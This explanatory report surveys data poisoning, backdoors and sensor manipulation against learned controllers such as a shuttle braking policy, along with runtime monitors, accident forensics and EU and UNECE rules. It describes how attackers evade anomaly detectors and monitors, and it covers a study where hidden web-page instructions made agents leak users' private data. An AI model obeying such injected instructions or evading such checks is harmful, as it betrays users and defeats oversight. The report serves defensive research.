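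In its meta-review of the paper (2020), NeurIPS questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description and suggested a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and are therefore more likely to pick up triggers that match the correct label. Some of Weng and colleagues' own results support this claim. On MNIST, a classifier with both adversarial training and extra noise-removing layers had a robust accuracy of 90.6%, while the backdoor worked 20.8% of the time, barely more than with ordinary training.

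Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect on backdoors depends on which disturbances the classifier trains on. The usual method limits how much each pixel's brightness can change. On CIFAR-10, backdoors became more effective as this limit rose to 12/255 of the brightness range, in line with the earlier finding. At 16/255, their success rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on normal images also dropped to about 70%.

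Training on images with slightly shifted pixels worked well against small patches. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3%, while normal accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. It didn't work well against a faint pattern blended over the whole image, but training with brightness changes stopped that attack. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% and normal accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, one backdoor still worked 23% of the time, and accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%.

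A shuttle supplier might accept that drawback for a camera network if the attack were likely enough. There is no obvious equivalent of shifting the pixels for a policy that observes only speeds and gaps.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains when adversarial training should help. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. Adversarial training requires the classifier to give the same answer with and without the mark, but the training data label marked and unmarked stop signs differently. The classifier can't satisfy both, so its training error stays high, a sign that the data may be corrupt. If the error is low, the classifier is robust to the backdoor.

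The proof assumes that the developer knows which kinds of marks are possible, has enough data and can find the classifier with the lowest training error. Manoj and Blum also ran trials on MNIST, where training error did rise with the share of poisoned images.

Weng and colleagues' attack produces no such contradiction because every poisoned image has its correct label. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though Gao and colleagues' results show that the type and size of the disturbance matter too. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels, and an attacker who raises the reward for coasting at every similar gap would create no contradiction either.

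Manoj and Blum also proved that, under similar assumptions, finding and removing enough of the poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to training a backdoor-resistant classifier. A method that solves one problem can solve the other, at least when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. So in theory, screening the training data and making the model robust are more closely linked than the braking example suggests.

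### Poisoning aimed at adversarial training

Adversarial training can help a great deal against sabotage. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested a form of poisoning that cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 9%. With adversarial training, the same poison reduced accuracy only from 82% to 77%.

Their own attack has a different aim. It leaves normal accuracy intact and removes the robustness that the developer wanted from adversarial training. They explain it with a simple model in which a classifier can use one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose each weak clue points to the correct answer with an average strength of 0.1, and an attacker at runtime can shift it by 0.2:

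| Training data | Allowance for attack in training | Clue's strength in the worst case | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Ignore the weak clues |
| Poisoned: 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | Use the weak clues |
| Poisoned: 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Ignore the weak clues |

In the second row, the attacker has strengthened the weak clues in the training data, so they seem reliable even in the worst case. In operation they have their true strength of 0.1, and a shift of 0.2 makes them point to the wrong answer. Tao and colleagues proved that doubling the allowance, here to 0.4, always restores the intended robustness, although a smaller increase may be enough.

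On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered robust accuracy from 47.0% to 35.4%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. A supplier who tested only on normal images would think the new classifier was better. Raising the allowance from 8/255 to 14/255 increased robust accuracy to 48.6% but lowered normal accuracy to 80.0%.

The attack depends on controlling most of the data. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy on a standard test was almost the same as with no poisoning. One contributor among many would therefore achieve little, but a company that sold the whole dataset could do real damage.

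### Attacks that combine both threats

In *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches off a classifier's resistance to small disturbances when a trigger appears. The backdoor doesn't change the answer directly, so the attacker needs both the trigger and a disturbance to cause an error.

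The braking policy can illustrate this. Suppose an attacker alters the policy so that its threshold is 20 metres normally and 11 metres when a yellow sticker is in view. With the obstacle at 10 metres:

- The sticker alone has no effect, because 10 is below 11.
- A sensor error of 1.5 metres alone has no effect, because 11.5 is below 20.
- With both, the policy observes 11.5 metres, which is above 11, and doesn't brake.

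A supplier who tested the policy for robustness would find that it tolerates errors of almost 10 metres. A search for triggers that make it coast would also fail if the search used only accurate readings. Liu and colleagues call this "fake robustness". They trained a classifier to behave like an ordinary, fragile one when the trigger is present and like an adversarially trained one otherwise. They report attack success rates close to 100% in most experiments, including against defences designed only for backdoors or only for disturbances.

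### Defences designed for both

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found a connection between the two kinds of attack that a defender can use. When they altered images to make a clean classifier fail, its wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, whereas most of a backdoored classifier's wrong answers were the class that the attacker had chosen for the trigger. The altered images and the trigger seemed to activate the same parts of the network.

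Their defence disturbs images in this way, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. This first weakens the backdoor and then works like normal adversarial training. It also identifies poisoned images in the repair data, so the defender doesn't need a perfectly clean set. Niu and colleagues report that it outperforms leading backdoor defences.

The method depends on finding disturbances that resemble the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor makes that search practically impossible, so the method would presumably fail against it.

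Certificates that cover both threats are at an early stage. *FullCert* (2024) presents what it calls the first method to give deterministic guarantees against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs together. Training is harder to certify because poisoned data can change every weight, whereas a false input affects one decision by a fixed model, as *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) explains. That paper's method gives exact answers about poisoning, but it takes the order of the data and the network's random starting weights as given, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who tampers with those weights.

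No general law forces a defender to choose between the two kinds of protection. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved that, for some classification tasks, a defence against manipulated inputs can coexist with a watermark, which is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. A model that resists manipulated inputs could therefore still contain a backdoor, but the theory does not imply that adding this resistance makes a backdoor easier to plant.

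### Evidence from reinforcement learning

No published experiment seems to test whether adversarial training makes a reinforcement-learning policy easier or harder to backdoor. The image results are a reason to run one, but the effect could differ in size or even direction for a policy.

The closest tests do not measure whether protection against one threat helps against the other. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a runtime defence that checks each step for backdoor behaviour. The paper tests the defence against a recent version of Rathbun and colleagues' inception attack in Pong and Breakout. It also reports that the defence remains effective against random disturbances and against attackers who know how it works. But Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments showed that random disturbances are a weak substitute for observation manipulation.

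The TurtleBot3 experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that an extra sensor can interfere with a backdoor even when it wasn't meant as a defence, but that an attacker who plans for the sensor can largely overcome the interference. An independent sensor is therefore more useful if it feeds a separate monitor, which the attacker's training can't influence, than if it only gives the policy another input.

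### What carries over

Runtime assurance is the main control that can help against both threats, because the monitor checks whether the shuttle is about to hit something, whatever the cause. Suppose the shuttle approaches the obstacle at 6 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 6 metres to stop. With a margin of 2 metres, the monitor takes over 8 metres from the obstacle. Under either attack, the policy would start braking at less than 5 metres, which is too late.

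The monitor has to be independent of the policy, with its own sensor and with software that is delivered to the shuttle separately and signed with different keys. The table shows whether the monitor would brake in time if an attacker added 15 metres to the policy's radar reading, altered everything in the policy's update package, or did both.

| Monitor | False radar reading | Altered package | Both |
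|---|---|---|---|
| Same radar, same package | No | No | No |
| Own sensor, same package | Yes | No | No |
| Same radar, separate package | No | Yes | No |
| Own sensor, separate package | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor with its own sensor can also help investigators tell the attacks apart, because the distances it records will differ from a falsified radar reading but match a correct one.

It is hard to make two sensors completely independent. Suppose the radar and the monitor's sensor each give a dangerously wrong distance on one trip in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both sensors are wrong on one trip in a million. But if a shared clock or power supply makes both fail on one trip in 10,000, the combined risk is about a hundred times as high. Even this calculation is unreliable when there is an attacker, because someone who knows about both sensors can deliberately target both.

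The monitor also works best when it rarely has to act. Suppose it misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the shuttle meets 100 a day. With a sound policy, most of those misses do no harm because the policy has already braked. If an attacker has changed the policy's threshold to 5 metres, the monitor has to catch every obstacle, and the shuttle would collide with one about every 100 days. The operator should therefore withdraw a policy that often needs the monitor to intervene, even if the monitor has prevented every crash so far.

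A monitor that checks the distance ahead can't detect a policy that drives to the wrong stop or blocks a junction. There is also little experimental evidence for the combined protection. Neither the F-16 simulations nor the real rescue described earlier tested a monitor against an attacker who had altered the policy and was also falsifying its sensor readings.

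## Where do the two threats meet in an operating fleet?

An attacker who wants a whole fleet to run a bad policy may only need to falsify what a few shuttles observe, without any access to the supplier's servers. Shuttles record their driving, and suppliers train new policies on the recordings, so a false reading in March can change the policy that every shuttle runs in April.

### From false readings to training data

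A false reading that causes no harm on the road can still cause harm if a policy later trains on it. In the earlier examples, the attacker made the gap look longer than it was. Suppose the attacker makes it look shorter instead. The shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a stopped van, but the radar reads 12 metres. The policy brakes at once, and the shuttle stops after 16.7 metres, 3.3 metres behind the van. The radar error shrinks to zero during the stop. Nobody files a report because the shuttle stopped safely, but the log shows it starting to brake at 12 metres and stopping with room to spare. A policy that learns from enough of these records may wait until the gap really is 12 metres before braking, and the shuttle would then hit the van at about 5 metres per second.

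How much influence the false records have depends on how the supplier selects its training data. Suppose they make up 0.5% of the month's logs. Most driving is routine and teaches the policy little, so the supplier gives unusual events ten times the normal weight. If all the false records count as unusual and nothing else does, their share of the training set becomes

(0.005 × 10) / (0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 1) ≈ 4.8%

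If 5% of the genuine logs also count as unusual, the share is about 3.3%. Zhou and colleagues did severe damage with an even smaller share, though they could pick the most damaging records, which an attacker at the roadside can't.

An obvious safeguard is to train only on logs that set off no alarm. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, showed how an attacker can get past it. Their target was an attack detector, a neural network that learns how a water-treatment plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings stray too far from its predictions. Because normal behaviour drifts over time, operators retrain such detectors on recent data. The attacker's problem is

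minimise L(planned attack, w), where w = the detector's weights after training on clean data and poison

subject to: neither the poison nor normal data sets off an alarm

L measures how abnormal the planned attack looks to the retrained detector. The attacker controls one sensor and gradually moves its readings towards the values needed for the attack. Each small change stays below the alarm threshold, enters the training data, and makes a slightly larger change look normal. According to *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same problem, the attacker might alter the readings by replacing the sensor, changing its calibration or influencing it from outside.

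Kravchik and colleagues tried seven attacks on data from a water-treatment testbed, such as reporting a low water level until the tank overflows. When the detector examined two readings at a time, their simpler poisoning method hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. When it examined 30 at a time, six attacks still succeeded but needed 5 to 39. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped the defender, as did running two detectors with different sequence lengths. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to evade the short-sequence detector, 5 to evade the long-sequence one, and 62 to evade both at once.

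The attacker in these tests knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues used recorded data, not a running plant, and didn't test a policy that chooses actions. But a shuttle's sensor checks might well include a detector of this kind, and if the supplier retrains it on fleet logs, an attacker can weaken the check and the policy together.

### Poisoning through the environment

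The most direct evidence that outsiders can poison training through the environment comes from language-model agents. Developers often record the observations and actions of a capable "teacher" agent as it carries out tasks on websites or with software tools, then train a cheaper "student" to copy these recordings, called traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in the student. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the student send the user's private information to the attacker's server.

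The experiments used two standard tests: τ-Bench, in which the agent handles customer-service requests, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites. The table shows how often the agent took the malicious action when the trigger was present.

| Route | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces added directly | 97.1% with 100 traces (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 traces (1%) |
| Backdoored model, then training on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
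| Poisoned environment | 100% with 200 traces (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 traces (2.3%) |

In the third method, the attacker has no access to the training data. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher obeys it, and the student is trained on the recording of the teacher's mistake. In WebArena, before the student was trained on the recordings, one language model also inferred the goal of each recording and another discarded the poor ones.

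The trigger at runtime was the same hidden instruction, so the student might have been easy to fool even before training. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by showing the instruction to the untrained student. It worked 17% of the time in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.7% after training, so training made an existing weakness much more reliable. Backdoors normally require access to both training and runtime, but here one web page gave the attacker both.

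A developer might also have been pleased with the result, since the share of ordinary tasks the student completed rose from 22.6% to 43.8% in τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% in WebArena. In the direct-poisoning tests, which had a student trained on clean data for comparison, the poisoned student did about as well.

Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, did not reliably detect the poisoned traces. The best result was in WebArena, where one model detected 69.3% with no false alarms but missed more than 370. In τ-Bench, the most sensitive model detected 20.8%, missed 158, and flagged half of the clean traces. Boisvert and colleagues infer that the attack would still work after this filtering. That seems likely for τ-Bench, where 100 directly poisoned traces were enough. It is less certain for WebArena, where direct poisoning had no effect below 225 traces and they report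 near-total success only at 454.

When tested on the backdoored models, a defence that looks for unusual activity linked to recent weight changes caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and all of them in WebArena.

Most of the study used imitation, but one test added reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues took a directly poisoned τ-Bench student and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, with a reward for completing each one. Task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the reward could not correct the student's response to it. Similarly, further training without the yellow sticker would give a shuttle no signal to unlearn its response to the sticker.

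The attack had limits. With 5% poisoning in τ-Bench, it worked only 47% of the time on the smallest model, but over 99% of the time on three larger ones. In WebArena, a random string of characters worked as a trigger only 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a natural phrase. When the malicious action was to visit the attacker's website, which interrupted the user's task, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

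That last result matters for vehicles because a shuttle that accelerates into a van can't finish its task, whereas an agent that leaks data still can. If the supplier's reward penalises crashes and the log records them correctly, training would discourage the behaviour. False readings that hide the danger, like the 12-metre reading above, are therefore probably a greater concern for a shuttle fleet than recordings of obvious mistakes.

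### Checking logs before reuse

The supplier can keep new logs out of the training data until they pass independent checks. A delay of, say, a month allows time for reports of interference to arrive. If the authorities announce that someone was spoofing satellite signals near the station on 12 March, the supplier can remove every log from that area and date.

Several checks would help:

- **Physical consistency.** In the false braking record, the wheel sensors show that the shuttle travelled 16.7 metres while the gap to a stationary van shrank by only 8.7. Both can't be right.
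- **An outside view.** A roadside camera or another shuttle may have recorded the same scene. Kravchik and colleagues warn that redundant sensors in the same place, from the same supplier, protect against faults but not against targeted attacks.
- **Limits by source.** If all the false records come from one junction and the supplier limits any junction to 1% of the training weight, the attacker's share falls from 4.8% to 1%. This also helps keep the attack within the size that a training certificate, such as the multi-level one described earlier, can cover.
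- **A fixed reference.** If each new policy brakes 3% later than the last, it may pass a monthly comparison that tolerates 5%. After a year, the braking distance has shrunk by 31%. Comparing each policy with the original one, on test cases that never came from the fleet, would reveal this.

An alarm alone is a poor reason to delete a log. An unusual reading may come from an attack, but it may also record the rare event most useful for training the policy, so someone should examine it. Quarantine has a similar drawback, since it delays training on real new hazards.

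A policy that learns online, adjusting its weights as it drives, leaves no time for any of this. Its weights also change from the approved file for legitimate reasons, which makes tampering harder to detect. Keeping a vehicle's weights fixed and doing the learning elsewhere is safer, even though it lets an attacker target a policy that doesn't change.

Some fleets could use federated learning, in which each vehicle trains on its own logs and sends back only the changes to its weights. The supplier can't check the observations because it never sees them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) offers a partial remedy. The server saves copies of the shared model and of each participant's changes at intervals during training. If the finished model later misclassifies an input, the method uses these copies to identify the participants responsible.

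### Shared weak points

An independent monitor limits both threats only if no single failure can disable both the monitor and the policy's defences. Four ordinary design choices can make such a failure possible.

If the same key signs the policy and the monitor, anyone who steals it can replace both with versions that ignore the van. Uptane's deployment guide advises suppliers to protect their keys so that a theft affects only some of a vehicle's computers. The keys for the policy and the monitor should therefore be kept on separate servers.

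**Sensor checks in the policy package.** The cumulative-sum detector described earlier raises an alarm when its total passes 3. If an attacker changes that threshold to 300 in the policy package, the shuttle will still pass every driving test that uses correct readings, because the policy itself is unchanged. But false readings that would have set off an alarm will now go unnoticed. The supplier should deliver the checks separately from the policy and include deliberately false readings in its acceptance tests.

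**Shared training data.** If a learned detector and the policy train on the same logs, false records can teach the policy to brake late and the detector to classify late braking as normal. Two detectors trained on the same logs may share this fault. A fixed rule, such as the stopping-distance formula, isn't trained on the logs, so it can't acquire this fault from them.

A clock too far behind helps the freeze attack described earlier. According to the Uptane guide, a clock too far ahead makes the computer treat valid update information as expired and refuse the update. With lists that expire after about a day, a clock two days fast would be enough to block a fix for a known backdoor. If a shuttle sets its clock by satellite, one transmitter sending false satellite signals could therefore give it a false position and also stop it from receiving a safer policy.

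The guide says not to use GPS as a secure time source, because attackers often spoof civilian signals. It recommends an internet time service with cryptographic protection. Uptane's computers also reject any time earlier than the last one they accepted from the same signed source, which makes it harder to set their clocks back. A reliable clock also helps after an accident, when investigators need to match the shuttle's log with a roadside recording.

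### Working out what went wrong

Suppose a shuttle has hit a van. Investigators can narrow down the cause with three comparisons:

1. Compare every installed file with the approved copy, including the scaling values, settings and sensor checks.
2. Replay the authenticated observations from the log through the approved policy on a separate computer, and compare its actions with those the shuttle took.
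3. Compare the observations with independent sensors, such as a roadside camera or the monitor's own lidar.

The table gives the most likely explanation for each result.

| Files | Actions in replay | Observations | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | True | Artifact tampering | Reinstall the approved package, replace any stolen keys and check the other shuttles |
| Match | Match | False | Observation manipulation | Put exposed shuttles in a safe state, find the source and quarantine their logs |
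| Match | Match | True | A policy poisoned before approval, or an honest fault | Withdraw the policy everywhere, roll back to a clean version and examine the training records |
| Match | Differ | True | Weights changed in memory, interference with the brakes, or a faulty log | Copy the memory before switching off, then test the computer and brakes |
| Differ | Differ | False | Both attacks | Reinstall the package and deal with the false signal |
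| Differ | Match | True or false | Tampering that didn't affect this accident | Treat as tampering, and keep looking for the cause |

The replay has to start from the readings before they were scaled. The edited scaling file described earlier turns a gap of 12 metres into −0.2 instead of −0.76. If investigators give the approved package the original 12 metres, it brakes, and the difference from the shuttle's action reveals the tampering. If the log contains only the scaled value of −0.2, the approved network coasts as the shuttle did, so the replay misses the tampering. Investigators also need to allow for small rounding differences between computers and for any random choices the policy makes.

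Matching actions don't rule out that the policy was already poisoned when the supplier approved it. The policy in the earlier example should brake at 20 metres but waits until 5. If it was poisoned in training, the approved copy has the same fault, so at a true distance of 10 metres both the shuttle and the replay coast, and the files match. The replay shows only that the shuttle ran the approved policy as intended. To judge the policy itself, investigators need an outside standard, such as the stopping-distance formula or an older policy trained on different data.

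The same three results can occur without an attacker. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which Tesla's Autopilot braked sharply for a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. Presumably the software was the approved version and the camera correctly recorded what was there. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends that investigators always consider the possibility that a system did harm while working as built. It also advises treating evidence such as a difference in weights as an indication, not proof, of the cause.

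Feng and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs an accident in a simulator and looks for the smallest change that would have prevented it, first in the surroundings and then in the vehicle's settings. In one example, a car stopped suddenly on a roundabout behind a red truck. The car was set to brake for a possible red light when the estimated probability that braking was needed passed 0.1, and the truck had pushed that estimate to about 0.2. Removing the truck prevented the stop, and so did raising the threshold.

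The tests covered 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving two driving systems. The method identified a responsible setting in 10 of the types. In the other two, the systems lacked a feature that could have prevented the crash. The search was guided by comparing the messages between software modules. Without that step, the method found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

For a system that learns to drive end to end, including by reinforcement learning, the method can identify only the object that set off the accident. In a backdoor case, that would still help investigators find the trigger. If the shuttle brakes normally once the yellow sticker is removed from the simulation, the sticker is the trigger, although investigators don't yet know whether anyone planted it. But the method rebuilds the scene from the vehicle's satellite position and its measurements of nearby objects.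 If an attacker falsified those, the simulator would recreate the false scene, so investigators should check the observations first.

Finding false observations doesn't rule out a poisoned policy, since an attacker may have inserted a backdoor trigger into them. Investigators can replay the same moment with the false part removed, then with other errors of the same size. A sound policy should coast when a false reading shows a gap of 40 metres. If the policy accelerates fully in response to one odd pattern but not to similar ones, that suggests a backdoor, though it could also be a natural weakness.

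If the approved policy appears to be poisoned, the next step is to find the data that corrupted it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single wrong answer, groups training samples by their effect on the model's weights, and repeatedly rules out groups that did not cause the error. On image and malware classifiers, it found about 97% of the poisoned samples, and over 98% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. High precision matters because a false positive could lead to a data supplier being wrongly accused.

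The method needs the complete training data and assumes that no more than half of it is poisoned. It would not find an infected library like TrojanentRL's, and nobody seems to have tested it on a driving policy. Shan and colleagues also point out that a manipulated input or an inaccurate model can cause the same kind of error. *UTrace* (2024) describes a tool that ranks or names the contributors behind an error instead of the individual samples, and reports tests with ten poisoning attacks. This would suit a supplier that buys recordings from several companies.

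A wrong diagnosis can leave the real cause in place. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) studied language-model agents whose stored memories an attacker had poisoned. Standard diagnostic tools attributed every failure to the model, so a developer who trusted them would have replaced a sound model and left the poisoned memories in place for its successor. A shuttle supplier could make the same mistake after a spoofing attack. If it retrained the policy on that month's logs, the new policy would still be exposed to the same transmitter and might also have learned from its false signals.

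## What do standards and laws require for each threat?

The European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty to keep false readings out of training data, but that duty does not apply directly to road vehicles. The UN vehicle regulations cover false signals and tampered updates but have no specific requirement for training data.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, covers these systems' accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires providers to guard, "where appropriate", against attacks that include data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning (here, manipulating pre-trained components used in training).

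Like NIST's taxonomy, the article separates attacks on training from attacks on inputs. Providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to both. An August 2026 copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same wording, so the 2026 amendments did not change it.

Artifact tampering fits the list less well. The Act's concept of model poisoning covers a backdoored public policy that a supplier builds on, but not scaling values that someone edits after training. Those edits fall under a more general duty, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. It is unclear whether an employee who edits the file before release counts as an unauthorised third party.

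Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults, and this may involve redundant systems or a fail-safe plan. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker.

For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A fleet that trains on its own driving logs has a similar problem. But the shuttles' weights stay fixed between monthly updates, so it is debatable whether they "continue to learn".

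The article sets no minimum test, so one supplier might check its policy against gap errors of 1 metre and another against errors of 8 metres, and both could claim to have taken appropriate measures. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the Commission must encourage better ways to measure robustness. The Act's article on data governance covers where training data came from, which is closer to the provenance evidence that a poisoning investigation needs.

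### When the Act applies, and to which products

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. New units of the same type and model share the exemption. A supplier that releases a new policy every month could lose the exemption if new weights count as a significant design change, but the amendment's explanation of the exemption doesn't settle whether they do.

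Cars and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain technical rules under vehicle and aviation law. The 2026 amendment added this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation safety law. Until the Commission writes such rules, a shuttle supplier has no direct duty under Article 15.

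The amendment also moved machinery to Section B, but it requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Learned controllers in warehouse robots are therefore subject to a deadline that doesn't apply to those in shuttles.

Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic, so a European version of the roadside Interstate 24 speed-limit system could come directly under Article 15 in December 2027. Its supplier would then have an explicit duty to guard against poisoned data, but the supplier of a shuttle that follows the system's speed limits would not.

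### Cybersecurity approval for vehicles

Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes many of the rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne. The United States doesn't take part in this system.

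The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. It must also assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its protections and show how it manages risks from suppliers. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer underestimates the risk of poisoned training data, the authority may not test for it.

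After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year. Vehicles must also keep data that help investigators analyse an attack, and the same data would support the replay tests described earlier.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, along with mitigations. Several of them match attacks on the shuttle, but the listed mitigation often leaves a gap:

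| Threat in the annex | Listed mitigation | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | An attacker rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | A false radar reflection needs no remote access |
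| Manipulation of what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The attacker works from outside the vehicle |
| Falsified settings for key functions, such as braking | Access control | Someone with legitimate access changes the settings |
| Software corrupted before it enters an intact update process | Secure update procedures | The procedures deliver the corrupted software securely |

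The threat in the last row is the closest to a poisoned policy. Its listed mitigation is a poor match, because in this threat the update process already works. The annex doesn't mention training data or learned models, and it doesn't list misleading patterns painted on the road.

Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those in the annex, and must find another mitigation if the listed one isn't enough. An authority could use these clauses to ask about poisoned recordings or painted patterns. The annex lists comparing data from different sources as something that "could" help against falsified records such as mileage and speed, but it doesn't require a second sensor to measure the gap to the vehicle in front.

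### Approval of software updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified system for managing updates and to document that the update process is secure. According to *UNECE R156*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, they must be able to show at any time which software version runs on which vehicle type. The regulation doesn't prescribe a design, so Uptane or model signing could provide some of this protection.

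The manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any existing approval, and how and when vehicles can install it. The manufacturer must also confirm in this record that installation will be safe and secure and that the update has passed verification and validation.

Suppose the shuttle's April policy learned a backdoor from poisoned drives. The manufacturer records that the update improves braking comfort, affects speed control and has passed its tests. It then signs the package and delivers it securely. The record is accurate, but it doesn't show which drives the policy learned from. The authority could approve the update as software without seeing evidence about its training data.

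The regulation also requires protection against manipulation before the update process begins. This requirement should cover someone who swaps the weights on the supplier's server. It fits poisoned training less well, because the poisoned weights are exactly what the supplier's training run produced.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarises proposed guidance on how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits. The guidance would not be mandatory, but it would be a convenient place to ask for a provenance record with each learned policy.

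### Engineering standards and driverless vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that Regulation 155 maps closely onto it. The standard sets out a general process for identifying threats, rating their risks and managing suppliers. A team could apply that process to training data and sensors, but it would cover dataset poisoning only if someone on the team thought of that threat.

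ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It includes the data and development process behind a learned component, which the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, doesn't address specifically. ISO/PAS 8800 mainly addresses unsafe behaviour caused by faults and limitations, not by attackers. A manufacturer would need to use both standards, the first to check whether the recordings include enough wet roads and the second to determine who could have altered them. Neither is law, though a contract may require them.

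In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, including fully driverless vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One is a type-approval regulation, which UNECE has numbered 185. It can't take effect before late December 2026, because UN regulations enter into force only after a six-month period for objections (European Commission, 2025).

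A parallel regulation is meant for countries with other approval systems. It requires a safety management system, testing in simulation and on real roads, monitoring after release, and a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. An authority could reasonably expect that argument to explain why the manufacturer trusts its training data and sensors.

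### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have so far focused on models that stop learning before they enter service. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist or work with people. It covers models that engineers train in advance and then freeze, and leaves reinforcement learning and learning in service for later. Under the guidance, applicants should manage their training data carefully and identify security risks to the data and the finished system. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach into more formal specifications.

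The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a similar distinction in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, between "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Engineers can examine the finished version of a learned system before approval, but evidence from before approval may no longer describe a learning system once it is flying. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not set approval requirements.

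Freezing a policy doesn't remove a backdoor or correct a false altitude reading, so applicants would still need separate evidence for each threat. Meeting ASTM F3269, the aircraft standard for monitors and backup controllers, could provide part of the evidence for the runtime threat, but the standard is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

### Government guidance

Two sets of joint guidance are more specific about AI than most of the binding vehicle rules. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. It covers risks in the data supply chain and maliciously altered data, and recommends tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures to detect changes. A shuttle supplier could already apply this advice to recorded drives.

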